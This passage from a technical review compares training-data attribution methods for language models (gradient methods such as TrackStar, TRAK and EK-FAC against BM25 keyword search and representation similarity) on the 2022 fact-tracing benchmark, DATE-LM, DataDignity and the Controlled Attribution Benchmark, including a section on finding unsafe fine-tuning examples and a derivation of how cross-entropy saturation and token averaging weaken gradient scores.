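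*LoRIF* (Li, Le et al., 2026) compared tail-patch scores with retraining on GPT2-small (124 million parameters). The researchers trained 500 models on random halves of the data and measured how well each method's scores predicted the models' performance on a query. Among gradient methods, tail-patch scores rose almost linearly with how well the method predicted performance. Representation similarity was farthest from this trend, and the researchers suspect this is because it doesn't use gradients. They didn't test BM25. Tail-patch scores are therefore a reasonable way to compare gradient methods with each other, but this experiment doesn't justify using them to compare a gradient method with keyword search. The experiment also provides retraining evidence for TrackStar, whose best scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the retraining results, compared with 0.01 for representation similarity.

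In another experiment, however, BM25 found more influential texts than TrackStar. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained a small GPT-2-style model on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia and traced 25 sentences the model had generated back to its training texts. One training step on BM25's top ten texts together changed the sentence's probability by 57.0%, compared with 8.9% for TrackStar's top ten and 8.8% for ten random texts.

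Their measure differs in important ways from the original because it counts decreases as well as increases and expresses the change as a share of the starting probability. They also left the queries out of TrackStar's Hessian estimate, although doing so had made little difference to tail-patch scores in the original tests. They think BM25 did well because the generated sentences shared many words with the training text. If so, keyword search can find influential text when a model's output stays close to the wording of its training text, and a gradient method may do no better than chance even on a test that resembles its own formula.

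Chang and colleagues' tables don't include random texts as a control. *STRIDE* (2026) does, by subtracting the effect of random examples in its version of the score. The closest substitute in Chang and colleagues' tables is TRAK, which almost never found a supporting sentence and scored −0.02%. This suggests the gains for BM25 and TrackStar aren't just the effect of any additional training step.

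### Influential texts that don't state the fact

When a fact occurs in C4 between 100 and 1,000 times, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages state it. About another 40% don't state it but contain at least part of the name of the subject or the answer. Chang and colleagues describe several kinds of passage that rank highly without stating the fact.

Some retrieved passages support the fact only indirectly. For the native language of the poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema (Dutch), the top passage says that he was born in Amsterdam to a Dutch family. Other passages only share part of a name with the query. The query about where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa) brings up a biography of a different Alemayehu, a political scientist, and then a comment on a song whose title includes both "Addis Ababa" and "Alemayehu". A model could learn from these passages to associate the name with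 Ethiopia and guess the capital.

A third kind of result repeats the form of the fact but is about different entities. For "Disneyland is named after", the top passage explains that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. Other results look like plain errors. For the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage advertises a podcast about comics and nostalgia.

Many of these passages share words with the query, so matching passages with different wording is often not what separates TrackStar from BM25. Across all queries, 62% of TrackStar's passages contain at least part of the answer. BM25 usually ranks passages with both names higher, while TrackStar often ranks a passage with one name above a passage that states the fact. The tail-patch scores support TrackStar's rankings on average, but nobody has tested whether the model's answer changes when it is retrained without the Alemayehu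 passages.

The same analysis can help explain wrong answers. Of the 1,592 queries the model got wrong, 28.5% had at least one passage in the top ten that supported the wrong answer. Many of these answers were reasonable. For example, the model said that Ricky Gervais works as an actor, where the benchmark expected "comedian". For most of the other wrong answers, the top passages matched only part of the query, as they would if the model had guessed from a name.

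Chang and colleagues also trained models with 154 million and one billion parameters, and TrackStar's MRR rose with both model size and the amount of training. They conclude that more capable models rely more on texts that state a fact. Another possibility is that gradients from better models are less noisy, so the same method makes fewer mistakes. MRR can't distinguish these explanations because it measures only how highly the supporting texts rank. Even in the largest model, finding support still differs from finding influence, since the texts TrackStar retrieves have higher tail-patch scores than sentences that state the fact.

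### What happens when the texts are removed

Retraining an eight-billion-parameter model without certain passages would take too much computation. The clearest retraining comparison between BM25 and a gradient method comes from a smaller experiment by Park and colleagues. They wanted to know why TRAK had lost to BM25 on the 2022 benchmark. They chose 50 facts that a 300-million-parameter version of mT5 got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. They then removed training examples in three ways, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining examples, and averaged the results over eight models.

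| Examples removed | Number removed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's top 500 for each fact | 17,914 | 34% |
| BM25's top 500 for each fact | 18,146 | 10% |
| All sentences labeled as stating the facts | 10,780 | 12% |

The last row is the most surprising because the models still got 88% of these facts right after fine-tuning on data with no labeled statements of them. Park and colleagues suggest three explanations. The labels may miss some statements of a fact. The models may combine two facts, such as that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt. Or they may learn a pattern from other sentences. For example, a sentence that calls a person from Bulgaria "Bulgarian" could help them call a person from Korea "Korean".

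A fourth possible explanation is that mT5 had partly learned the answer from Wikipedia during pretraining, and fine-tuning taught it how to give that answer. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem in their benchmark by inventing every fact, so the model can learn each one only from the documents that state it.

Park and colleagues don't report what happens after removing 18,000 random examples. Some of the fall is probably chance, because they selected facts that the original fine-tuned model got right, and a newly trained model would miss a few of them anyway. This makes the 10% and 12% hard to interpret, but chance can't easily explain why removing TRAK's examples caused a fall three times as large as removing BM25's.

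This is good evidence that support and influence differ, because it tests influence by removing texts and doesn't favor methods that only predict the effect of one gradient step. But it covers only 50 facts and one small model, and the gradient method that did best here failed completely in Chang and colleagues' full-scale test. So a gradient method that passes a retraining test on one model may need to be tested again before anyone relies on it for a larger one.

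### OLMoTrace: exact matches in seconds

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper way to search training data, which the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, has made available to the public. The tool takes a response from one of the institute's OLMo models and finds phrases that appear word for word in the training data. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens, almost 30 times as many as C4 contains, in about 4.5 seconds for an average response. It runs on ordinary processors with 40 TB of disk space, less than half of what TrackStar's index needs.

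The program is fast because it sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find the longest match for a stretch of the response, it looks up where that stretch would fall in the sorted list and compares it with the entries on either side. It keeps the longest and rarest phrases, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents with BM25, using the prompt and response as the query.

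OLMoTrace is a text-only method, so it would return the same documents for any model that gave the same response. Liu and colleagues therefore warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the response, or even as "supporting evidence or citations". A document can share a phrase with the response but be about something else, or be wrong. A language model rated the relevance of the top document at an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

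Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues go further. They justify searching for shared words with the heuristic that texts containing the same words as the model's output "are likely to be influential", and they recommend OLMoTrace for fact checking and for understanding how a model learned arithmetic. In one example, the model correctly calculates that there are 210 ways to choose four items from ten, and OLMoTrace finds the same calculation in the fine-tuning data. This match doesn't show whether the model memorized the calculation or learned the general method, because it would have written the same line either way. Telling these apart would require removing the matching examples and retraining, or giving the model similar problems that don't occur in its training data.

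Exact matching can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name breaks a match into shorter pieces that many documents share, and the true source often no longer ranked first for passages of more than 15 tokens. A method that compared sets of small code fragments had a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) 30 to 45 percentage points higher.

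Opinions and decisions may contain little text that can be matched to the corpus. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on an OLMo model's answers to moral questions. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. A decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning before it, so a low share is expected. But even a match for a short decision would explain little, since the same few words could appear in many unrelated documents.

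## DATE-LM and DataDignity: benchmarks that break the word overlap

BM25 does well on fact-tracing benchmarks partly because a text that states a fact usually names the same people and places as the query. Two newer benchmarks try to remove this advantage. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the answers in some training examples with false ones. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) uses thousands of invented encyclopedia articles and adds near-copies with the answers taken out. DATE-LM also has two tests that don't involve facts, one on choosing training data and one on finding unsafe training examples.

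### How DATE-LM swaps entities

Jiao and colleagues start from short factual prompts, such as "Caciocavallo was created in the country of" (Italy). They choose 20 entity swaps, such as Microsoft for Google or piano for guitar, and for each one they change the answer in half of the relevant training examples, leaving the rest true. One swap replaces Italy with Canada, so the model learns that caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, comes from Canada. The training set has 5,473 examples, including 3,000 unrelated facts.

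After fine-tuning a model on this set, the researchers test it on prompts they had held back. The true answer to one of these, "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in", is also Italy, but the model now answers "Canada". A prompt becomes a query only if the model gives the swapped answer in all five runs. The training examples to find are mainly those with the same swap, such as the one about the cheese.

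On the 2022 benchmark, a correct sentence for this query would have named Ferrero. The sentence about cheese shares only "in" with the prompt, plus "Canada" if the search includes the answer. If the training set also contains "Gustav Mahler's life ended in Vienna", BM25 may well rank that sentence above the one about cheese, because it shares "life", "ended" and "in" with the query, even though it has nothing to do with the swap.

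### Results on the swapped facts

Each cell in the table gives Recall@50, with MRR in brackets. LESS uses gradient cosine similarity with an optimizer correction and random projection. DataInf approximates the inverse Hessian faster than EK-FAC does.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.313 (0.826) | 0.236 (0.683) | 0.305 (0.771) |
| Representation similarity | 0.625 (0.965) | 0.552 (0.758) | 0.376 (0.790) |
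| Gradient dot product | 0.226 (0.303) | 0.465 (0.786) | 0.466 (0.768) |
| Gradient cosine | 0.626 (0.970) | 0.584 (0.839) | 0.493 (0.836) |
| LESS | 0.491 (0.991) | 0.573 (0.807) | 0.500 (0.772) |
| DataInf | – | 0.475 (0.785) | 0.472 (0.765) |
| EK-FAC | – | 0.485 (0.881) | 0.465 (0.766) |

Jiao and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that attribution methods consistently outperform BM25 and representation similarity. Gradient cosine does outperform BM25, finding about twice as many of the correct examples. But on the largest model, gradient cosine only ties with representation similarity, and the plain dot product does worse than BM25. On Pythia-1B, four of the five gradient methods have almost the same MRR as BM25.

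The tie on the largest model may be partly a ceiling effect. About 2,470 training examples involve the chosen entities, and half of them have a swapped answer, or about 62 per swap. If all 62 count as correct, a perfect top 50 has a recall of only 0.81. Swaps with more examples have a lower ceiling and supply more of the queries. Scores of 0.625 and 0.626 could therefore both be close to the maximum.

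Each model also has few queries. The dataset's Hugging Face page, *Counterfact*, lists 66 for Pythia-1B, 36 for Llama-3.2-1B and 115 for Llama-3.1-8B. With 36 queries, moving the first correct example from second place to first on two of them raises the MRR by 0.03. The smaller differences in the table therefore don't mean much, and the columns aren't strictly comparable because each model has its own queries.

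### Do swapped entities test meaning?

Jiao and colleagues want their benchmark to reward methods that capture "deeper semantic contributions". But a sentence about cheese from Canada is unrelated in meaning to Ferrero's death, and nobody could cite it as evidence for the answer. The two are connected only because the model learned a substitution from sentences like the one about cheese and applied it to the one about Ferrero. The benchmark is therefore closer to a test of influence than of support, and it favors methods that use the model.

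It also leaves the answer itself as a lexical shortcut. BM25's MRR of 0.68 to 0.83 means it usually ranks a correct example first or second, probably because it matches "Canada". A search for the answer alone, without "life" and "ended", might have found many more correct examples. Akyürek and colleagues included a similar rule as a baseline, but DATE-LM has none. Representation similarity may benefit from the same shortcut. The model computes its next word from its final hidden state, so prompts that lead to "Canada" should have similar final states whatever they are about.

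The swaps probably also help gradient methods by removing saturation, since a false answer contradicts what the model learned in pretraining. Without training on these facts, Llama-3.1-8B gave the true answer 85.5% of the time and the swapped answer 1.9% of the time. With that training, it gave the true answer 37.2% of the time and the swapped answer 43.6% of the time.

Jiao and colleagues also ran the same methods on a version of the 2022 benchmark. On Llama-3.1-8B, BM25 had a Recall@50 of 0.866, compared with 0.370 for representation similarity and 0.257 for gradient cosine. The order reverses on the swapped facts, but the new test changes the word overlap, the definition of a correct example and the size of the gradients at once, so the reversal can't show how much of BM25's earlier lead came from shared words. Adding lexical distractors, which are wrong texts that repeat the query's words,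 would test this more directly.

### Retraining separates methods that tie on recall

The researchers then removed each method's top ten examples per entity and retrained the models. They had chosen only queries to which the models gave the swapped answer, so the rate before removal was 100%. After retraining, Llama-3.1-8B gave the swapped answer 1.0% of the time with gradient cosine's examples removed, 20.2% with representation similarity's, 27.3% with BM25's and 32.5% with the dot product's. Gradient cosine and representation similarity had nearly identical recall and MRR on this model, but removing their examples had very different effects on its behavior.

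There was no control with random removals, so some of each fall is probably due to chance. Chance can't easily explain the gap between 1.0% and 20.2%, but gradient cosine's lead over the next-best method was much smaller or absent on the two smaller models.

The mismatch was even larger on the 2022 benchmark. LESS had an MRR of 0.010 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.850 for BM25. But the model got 29.3% of the facts right after retraining without LESS's top ten examples, compared with 39.3% after retraining without BM25's. Park and colleagues had found the same pattern with TRAK on a much smaller model.

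### Choosing pretraining data

DATE-LM's second test measures whether attribution can pick useful new training data. Jiao and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on web text and stopped after 10,000 or 30,000 steps. Each method scored one million passages against LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. For each method, they then trained the model for 200 more steps on the 100,000 passages that method selected. The table shows the model's average accuracy on seven other tests and each method's compute relative to random selection.

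| Selection method | After 10,000 steps | After 30,000 steps | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.73 | 49.83 | 1× |
| BM25 | 47.49 | 50.26 | 1× |
| Representation similarity | 47.54 | 50.23 | 4.3× |
| Gradient cosine | 47.56 | 50.26 | 11× |
| MATES | 47.76 | 50.13 | 1.13× |
| Educational-value classifier | 47.73 | 50.63 | 1.07× |

MATES trains a small language model to predict how much one training step on a passage would help. The classifier only scores how educational a passage is, without using the studied model or LAMBADA.

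Repeating a run with a different random seed changes the average by up to 0.1, so BM25, representation similarity and gradient cosine are indistinguishable at both stages, though gradient cosine uses 11 times the compute. The gains over random selection and the classifier's lead at 30,000 steps are both larger than 0.1. The researchers also added random noise to the scores to make the selected passages more varied. They reported each method at the best of four noise levels, which gives every method a small advantage over random selection. At a badly chosen level, some methods did worse than random.

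The ranking also depends on which tests go into the average. DATE-LM's *Data Attribution Methods Leaderboards* add two tests, LogiQA and WinoGrande, which move representation similarity from fourth place to first at 10,000 steps.

For fine-tuning, each method chose 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples to improve Llama-3.1-8B on one particular test. Jiao and colleagues repeated the random selection three times, which gives a direct measure of chance:

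| Selection method | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (math) | BBH (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, three runs | 59.4–60.9 | 59.1–60.1 | 65.3–66.3 |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| Representation similarity | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 |
| Representation similarity, weighted average over tokens | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| Gradient cosine | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

Gradient cosine did worse than all three random runs on two of the tests, and LESS did worse than all three on the other. The only clear gain came from the weighted version of representation similarity, which scored 1.5 points above the best random run on general knowledge, the same as the gap between the best and worst random runs.

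### Finding unsafe training examples

In the third test, the researchers hid between 66 and 97 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones. Each method is given 10 to 30 other unsafe examples and ranks the training data by closeness to them. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. A ranking that puts every hidden unsafe conversation above all the harmless ones scores 1, and a random ranking scores below 0.01.

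A harder version adds 66 to 121 safe look-alikes, in which a user makes a harmful request and the assistant refuses. In one unsafe example, a user asks how to convince people that the Rwandan genocide never happened, and the assistant explains how to spread the lie. In one look-alike, a user asks how to treat women as the Taliban do, and the assistant declines.

| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
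|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.269 | 0.253 |
| Representation similarity, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Gradient cosine, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| LESS, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| LESS, Pythia-1B | 0.704 | 0.515 |

WildGuard and Llama Guard are language models fine-tuned to recognize harmful text. They process the assistant's reply, so they rarely label a refusal as harmful. Representation similarity is almost perfect without the look-alikes, but when they are included, it and the gradient methods rank many refusals as unsafe. Jiao and colleagues suggest that these methods respond to style even when the intent is the opposite.

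The choice of text classifier matters. OpenAI's tool did much worse than WildGuard, and WildGuard itself scored only about 0.55 on one of the three sets of unsafe data. It scored 0.93 on another set, which its own developers created. This approach also requires a classifier already trained for the kind of harm in question, which may not exist for less familiar problems such as emergent misalignment (broad misbehavior after training on narrow data).

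A good classifier may also miss the examples that affect the model's behavior most. In the version without look-alikes, the researchers removed the 30 examples ranked highest by each of four methods in turn, retrained, and measured how often the models complied fully with harmful requests. Removing LESS's picks gave the lowest rate in all nine combinations of model and dataset, although WildGuard was usually better at identifying unsafe examples.

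Individual results are noisy. Representation similarity identified the unsafe examples in one dataset almost perfectly, but removing the 30 examples it ranked highest raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate from 60% to 74%. Removing unsafe examples shouldn't make a model more harmful, so differences of about ten points could be chance, though nine wins out of nine are harder to explain by chance.

### DataDignity: invented articles and anti-documents

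Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier test how well methods find documents that support a model's answer. They had language models write 3,537 articles about things that don't exist, then trained nine models of one to eight billion parameters on them. Each article has five questions, which the models didn't see in training, with answers of at most five words.

Suppose an article says that the invented town of Velmora holds its lantern fair in October. The benchmark adds three kinds of variant:

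- A paraphrase gives the same facts in other words and counts as correct.
- A "retro-generated" document hides the answers in an article on an unrelated topic, such as bridge design, and also counts as correct. The instructions for writing it ask for the meaning of each answer, but not for the question. It may therefore mention the tenth month without mentioning Velmora, in which case it doesn't support the answer.
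- An anti-document keeps the article's topic and most of its wording, but changes or deletes the facts needed for the five questions. It counts as wrong.

For the question "When does Velmora hold its lantern fair?", keyword search would give the article and its anti-document almost the same score, because they may differ only in the word "October". The anti-document tests support more directly than DATE-LM does, since it contains nearly all the right words but doesn't support the answer.

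The researchers also disguise the questions in four ways. They replace at least half of the important words with unrelated ones, frame the question as coming from a historian or journalist, put irrelevant sentences before it, or rewrite it as something like a riddle. They measure Recall@10, the share of answers with at least one correct document in the top ten.

| Question | Best retrieval baseline | SteerFuse | Trained scorer |
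|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Words replaced | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

The baseline column shows the best of eleven baselines, chosen separately for each model and question type. Its average is 37.3%. In a version with seven baselines, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier gave the average as 35.0%. The trained scorer beat the best baseline in 41 of 45 combinations of model and question type.

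Recall@10 is a loose test of whether a method can reject anti-documents, because a method that ranks an anti-document first and the real article second still gets full credit. Recall@1 is stricter, and the gap between the trained scorer and the best baseline is often wider there. For the original questions on Qwen3-8B, the best baseline falls from 43.1% at Recall@10 to 12.5% at Recall@1, while the trained scorer falls from 78.1% to 59.5%.

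The benchmark also provides little evidence about keyword search, because it doesn't include BM25. Its only lexical baseline is MinHash, which estimates the fraction of two texts' combined distinct words (or short phrases) that appear in both. If a five-word answer is compared with an article of 300 distinct words, the score can't exceed about 0.02, even if the article contains every word of the answer. MinHash found a correct document at most 0.5% of the time. BM25 doesn't have this problem, and the original questions presumably often name the invented subject, which it could match.

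DataDignity also doesn't include a gradient method or a retraining test. The researchers trained the models on the variants too, so even an anti-document could have influenced an answer. They warn against treating a high rank as proof that a document caused the response.

### What the trained scorer needs

The scorer is a small two-layer network that takes a vector for the answer and one for each candidate document. These vectors can be the studied model's final-layer hidden states averaged over tokens, embeddings from an outside model (SBERT), or both joined together. In the SBERT version, the answer vector is an embedding of the question and answer together. The researchers choose among the three versions for each model, using a validation set of original questions.

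The network $f$ maps both vectors into a new space, where the score of answer $r$ and document $D$ is their cosine similarity divided by a constant, 0.05. For an answer with a correct document $D^+$ and a set $\mathcal{N}$ of wrong ones, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s(r,D^+)}}{e^{s(r,D^+)}+\sum_{D\in\mathcal{N}}e^{s(r,D)}}$$

The loss is low when the correct document scores far above the wrong ones. The wrong ones include anti-documents, texts with similar embeddings, and random documents.

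Training therefore requires thousands of answers whose sources are already known. The researchers train on 80% of the articles, or about 14,000 questions, and test on the remaining 20%. Someone investigating an ordinary model has no such labels and would have to plant invented documents in its training data to get them. The training and test anti-documents also follow the same writing instructions, so the scorer may have partly learned to recognize how an edited article looks. The off-the-shelf embedding baselines had no chance to learn this.

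SteerFuse needs no labeled sources for training, though the researchers tune it on a validation set. It estimates how much the answer's probability would rise if the model's hidden state were pushed toward its state when reading a document. To avoid rerunning the model for every document, it compares the document's average hidden state with the output-layer vectors for the answer's words. It then combines the result with SBERT's similarity score.

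On the original questions, SteerFuse scored within about one point of the SBERT baseline for five of the models, but 29 to 37 points above it for the other four. The larger gaps are hard to reconcile with the researchers' analysis, in which SBERT accounts for about 96% of the gain from combining the two scores. Perhaps they ran the baselines differently for those four models.

If so, the trained scorer's lead is also too large. The scorer averages about 52% over all question types in both groups of models, but the best baseline averages 44.5% for the five models and 28.3% for the four. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier suggest that larger models' hidden states contain more information about sources, because the scorer's biggest gains were on larger models. But most of the difference in gains comes from the lower baselines.

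The scorer doesn't always need the studied model, either. The version that uses only SBERT embeddings, which is a text-only method with extra training, did best on the original questions, with a Recall@10 in the high 70s. Hidden states helped most when the researchers replaced words in the question. There, the version with hidden states scored more than three times as high as the SBERT version. But the replaced words don't mislead an outside embedding model that takes only the answer as input. On those questions, this model beat the trained scorer for three of the nine studied models, by as much as 8.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

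## The Controlled Attribution Benchmark: where gradient methods lose the signal

Gradient cosine beat BM25 on DATE-LM's swapped facts, but Jiao and colleagues had changed several properties of the older benchmark at once. Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) to vary properties like these separately. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on many versions of a dataset of invented facts, and checked how well each attribution method found the documents that state a given fact.

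### Invented functions and routing rules

In one task, each fact is a made-up function that returns the same value for every input, so f2, for example, always returns v2. The function and value names are new tokens that Yu and colleagues added to the model's vocabulary, so the model can't have learned anything about them in pretraining. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training documents, each 109 to 170 words long, in seven styles, including tutorial, test file and cheat sheet. The model then has to complete "The output of f2(67) is". No document about f2 contains the phrase "the output of" or uses an input between 1 and 100, so the model can't answer by repeating a sentence it has seen.

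The other task is to learn rules for sorting objects into two queues, Cedar and Birch. A document about suitcases gives eight worked cases and then the rule: a suitcase with a red strap goes to Birch, and any other goes to Cedar. Whether it is torn, heavy or locked makes no difference. The question is about a "valise" with a combination of properties that none of the worked cases had, and no training document uses the word "valise".

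Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents per fact (from 1 to 50) and the number of facts (25, 50 or 100). In the function task they also added one lexical distractor for each document, a single line that copies the form of the question but is about a different function, such as "The output of g2(41) is v2".

The separation isn't perfect, because the number of times the model saw each document changed with the number of documents per fact. Training without distractors always took about 1,000 steps, so with 50 facts the model saw each document 200 times when each fact had one document, but only four times when each fact had 50. The number of exposures per fact stayed at about 200.

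The benchmark measures Recall@*N*, the share of a fact's *N* documents that a method ranks among its top *N*. With 50 facts, a random ranking scores 0.02 for any *N*, or 0.01 with distractors, so having more documents per fact doesn't lower the score by itself.

### Recall collapses for TRAK and EK-FAC but not for BM25

Yu and colleagues report these results for 50 facts. They left out the sorting task with one document per fact because the models barely learned the rules from it.

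| Recall@*N* by documents per fact | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Functions** | | | | | |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Functions with distractors** | | | | | |
| TRAK | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
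| **Sorting rules** | | | | | |
| TRAK | – | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| EK-FAC | – | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| BM25 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TRAK and EK-FAC were among the best gradient methods on the function task. TrackStar never scored above 0.22 there, and the plain gradient dot product never scored above 0.12. Representation similarity did poorly on all three versions and scored 0.00 at every setting with distractors.

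Compression causes much of TRAK's fall. The version in the table reduces each gradient to 4,000 numbers, as Park and colleagues recommended. With 126,976 numbers, TRAK's recall on the function task fell only from 0.97 to 0.51, but distractors still reduced recall to almost zero.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the number of facts matters much less than the number of documents per fact. This holds for most methods but not for EK-FAC. With ten documents per fact, its recall fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when the number of facts rose from 50 to 100, a bigger drop than the one from 0.70 to 0.45 in the table.

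BM25 was also much faster, ranking the documents in about six seconds on an ordinary processor. The job that computed EK-FAC and two simpler gradient methods for 5,000 documents took 39 hours on one A100 graphics card.

BM25 does well because the function's name is rare. With 50 documents per fact and distractors, "f2" occurs in 50 of 5,000 documents, which gives it a rarity weight of 4.6 in the formula from the first section. "Output" occurs in at least half of them and has a weight of 0.7 or less. The distractors repeat only the question's common words, so they do little to mislead a keyword search, except perhaps through the number in the question. Each distractor uses a random input from 1 to 100, so about 25 of the 2,500 would contain "67", which could explain why BM25 slips to 0.89.

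Gradient methods seem to respond to the form of a text more than BM25 does. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true or false, multiple choice and JSON (a structured data format), and compared the gradients of the 35 datasets. Gradients from different benchmarks in the same format had an average cosine of about 0.4, after a correction for noise, while gradients from the same benchmark in two different kinds of format had a cosine of about zero. This held across eight models from four families. A line that copies the question's format exactly is therefore likely to have a gradient close to the question's.

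A method that ranks a distractor highly may be right about its influence. A line that ends in v2 and has exactly the question's form may well make the model slightly more likely to answer "v2", even though it doesn't support the fact. As a group, however, the distractors didn't help, since the models answered less accurately with them at every setting.

### Averaging over a document hides the evidence

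The loss on a document is the average of the losses on its tokens. Its gradient is therefore an average too, and so is its attribution score:

$$\text{score}(d,q)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in document $d$, and $s_t$ is the score that token $t$ would get by itself for query $q$. If only a few tokens carry the fact, the other tokens' scores can outweigh theirs, which Yu and colleagues call dilution.

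Suppose a correct document has 240 tokens. Five of them state the fact and score 10 each, and the remaining 235 score −0.1 on average. The document's mean score is (50 − 23.5)/240, or 0.11. A document about another function has no token scoring above 1, but its tokens average 0.2, so it ranks higher. If we average only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, the correct one scores about 5 and the other at most 1.

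Averaging also favors short texts. If one token scores 10 and the rest score zero, a 240-token document averages 0.04 and a 12-token distractor averages 0.83. The documents and distractors in the function task have roughly these lengths.

Short texts caused a similar problem in *Under the Influence*, which traced facts through models trained on Wikipedia. Of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores for each fact, 22% had no finite verb, and most of these contained one of the right names, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers blame unit normalization, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. TrackStar needs the same normalization to keep long, irrelevant passages out of its top results, so correcting the bias toward long texts may introduce a bias toward short ones.

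### Cross-entropy shrinks the gradient of what the model has learned

Developers train language models with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability $p$ that the model gives to the correct next token. Yu and colleagues compare it with the negative log-odds:

$$L_{\text{CE}}=-\log p,\qquad L_{\text{LO}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p}=-\log p+\log(1-p)$$

Both losses depend on the model's parameters $\theta$ only through $p$. By the chain rule, each gradient is the derivative with respect to $p$ times the gradient of $p$:

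$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{CE}}=-\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta p$$

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{LO}}=-\left(\frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{1-p}\right)\nabla_\theta p=-\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\,\nabla_\theta p$$

Dividing the first by the second leaves

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{CE}}=(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{LO}}$$

The two gradients point in the same direction, but cross-entropy multiplies the length by $1-p$, which causes saturation. This factor is 0.01 for a token the model predicts with probability 0.99, but 80 times as large, 0.8, for a token with probability 0.2.

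Cross-entropy multiplies each token's log-odds score by $1-p$, which can reverse the order of two tokens in the same document. Suppose the answer token has $p=0.99$ and scores 1 under the log-odds loss, while an irrelevant word has $p=0.2$ and scores 0.05. Under cross-entropy, the answer scores 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the irrelevant word scores 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The tokens that state the fact are often the ones the model predicts best, because it has learned the fact, which each document repeats.

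The log-odds gradient doesn't grow without bound as $p$ approaches 1, because $\nabla_\theta p$ shrinks at the same time. When the log-odds gradient is taken with respect to the scores the model gives each possible next token, its length is always between 1 and √2.

TRAK already used the log-odds, because this let Park and colleagues treat a neural network as a form of logistic regression. But the formula for logistic regression multiplies each training example's score by $1-p$, which largely restores the weighting of cross-entropy. With distractors, this weight determines the ranking. The models had memorized the real documents, so $1-p$ averaged 0.007 to 0.009 for them, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors, probably because random numbers can't be predicted. The weight therefore raises the distractors' scores relative to those of the real documents by a factor of about 20 or more.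 Yu and colleagues came across their fix when they removed the weight as an experiment and recall rose.

*Integrated Influence* (2025) describes the same problem for models trained with squared error, where an example that the model fits perfectly gets an influence of zero on every prediction. This can be wrong. For example, a straight line through two points fits both exactly, so both have zero influence, but removing either one would leave the slope undetermined.

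The models trained on cross-entropy, so replacing it for the training documents removes part of the justification for influence functions. Retraining is therefore needed to test whether the new scores find influential documents.

### What the repair fixes

Yu and colleagues' repair uses the log-odds loss and averages only the ten highest token scores in each document. They illustrate it with the plain gradient dot product on one of the hardest versions of the function task, which has 50 facts, 50 documents per fact and distractors:

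| Recall@50 | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Either change alone recovers about a third of the documents, and the two together recover all of them. The next table gives recall before and after the repair for 50 facts, averaged over the numbers of documents per fact. TRAK with dense projection has no token scores, so its repair removes only the $1-p$ weight.

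| Method | Functions | With distractors | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
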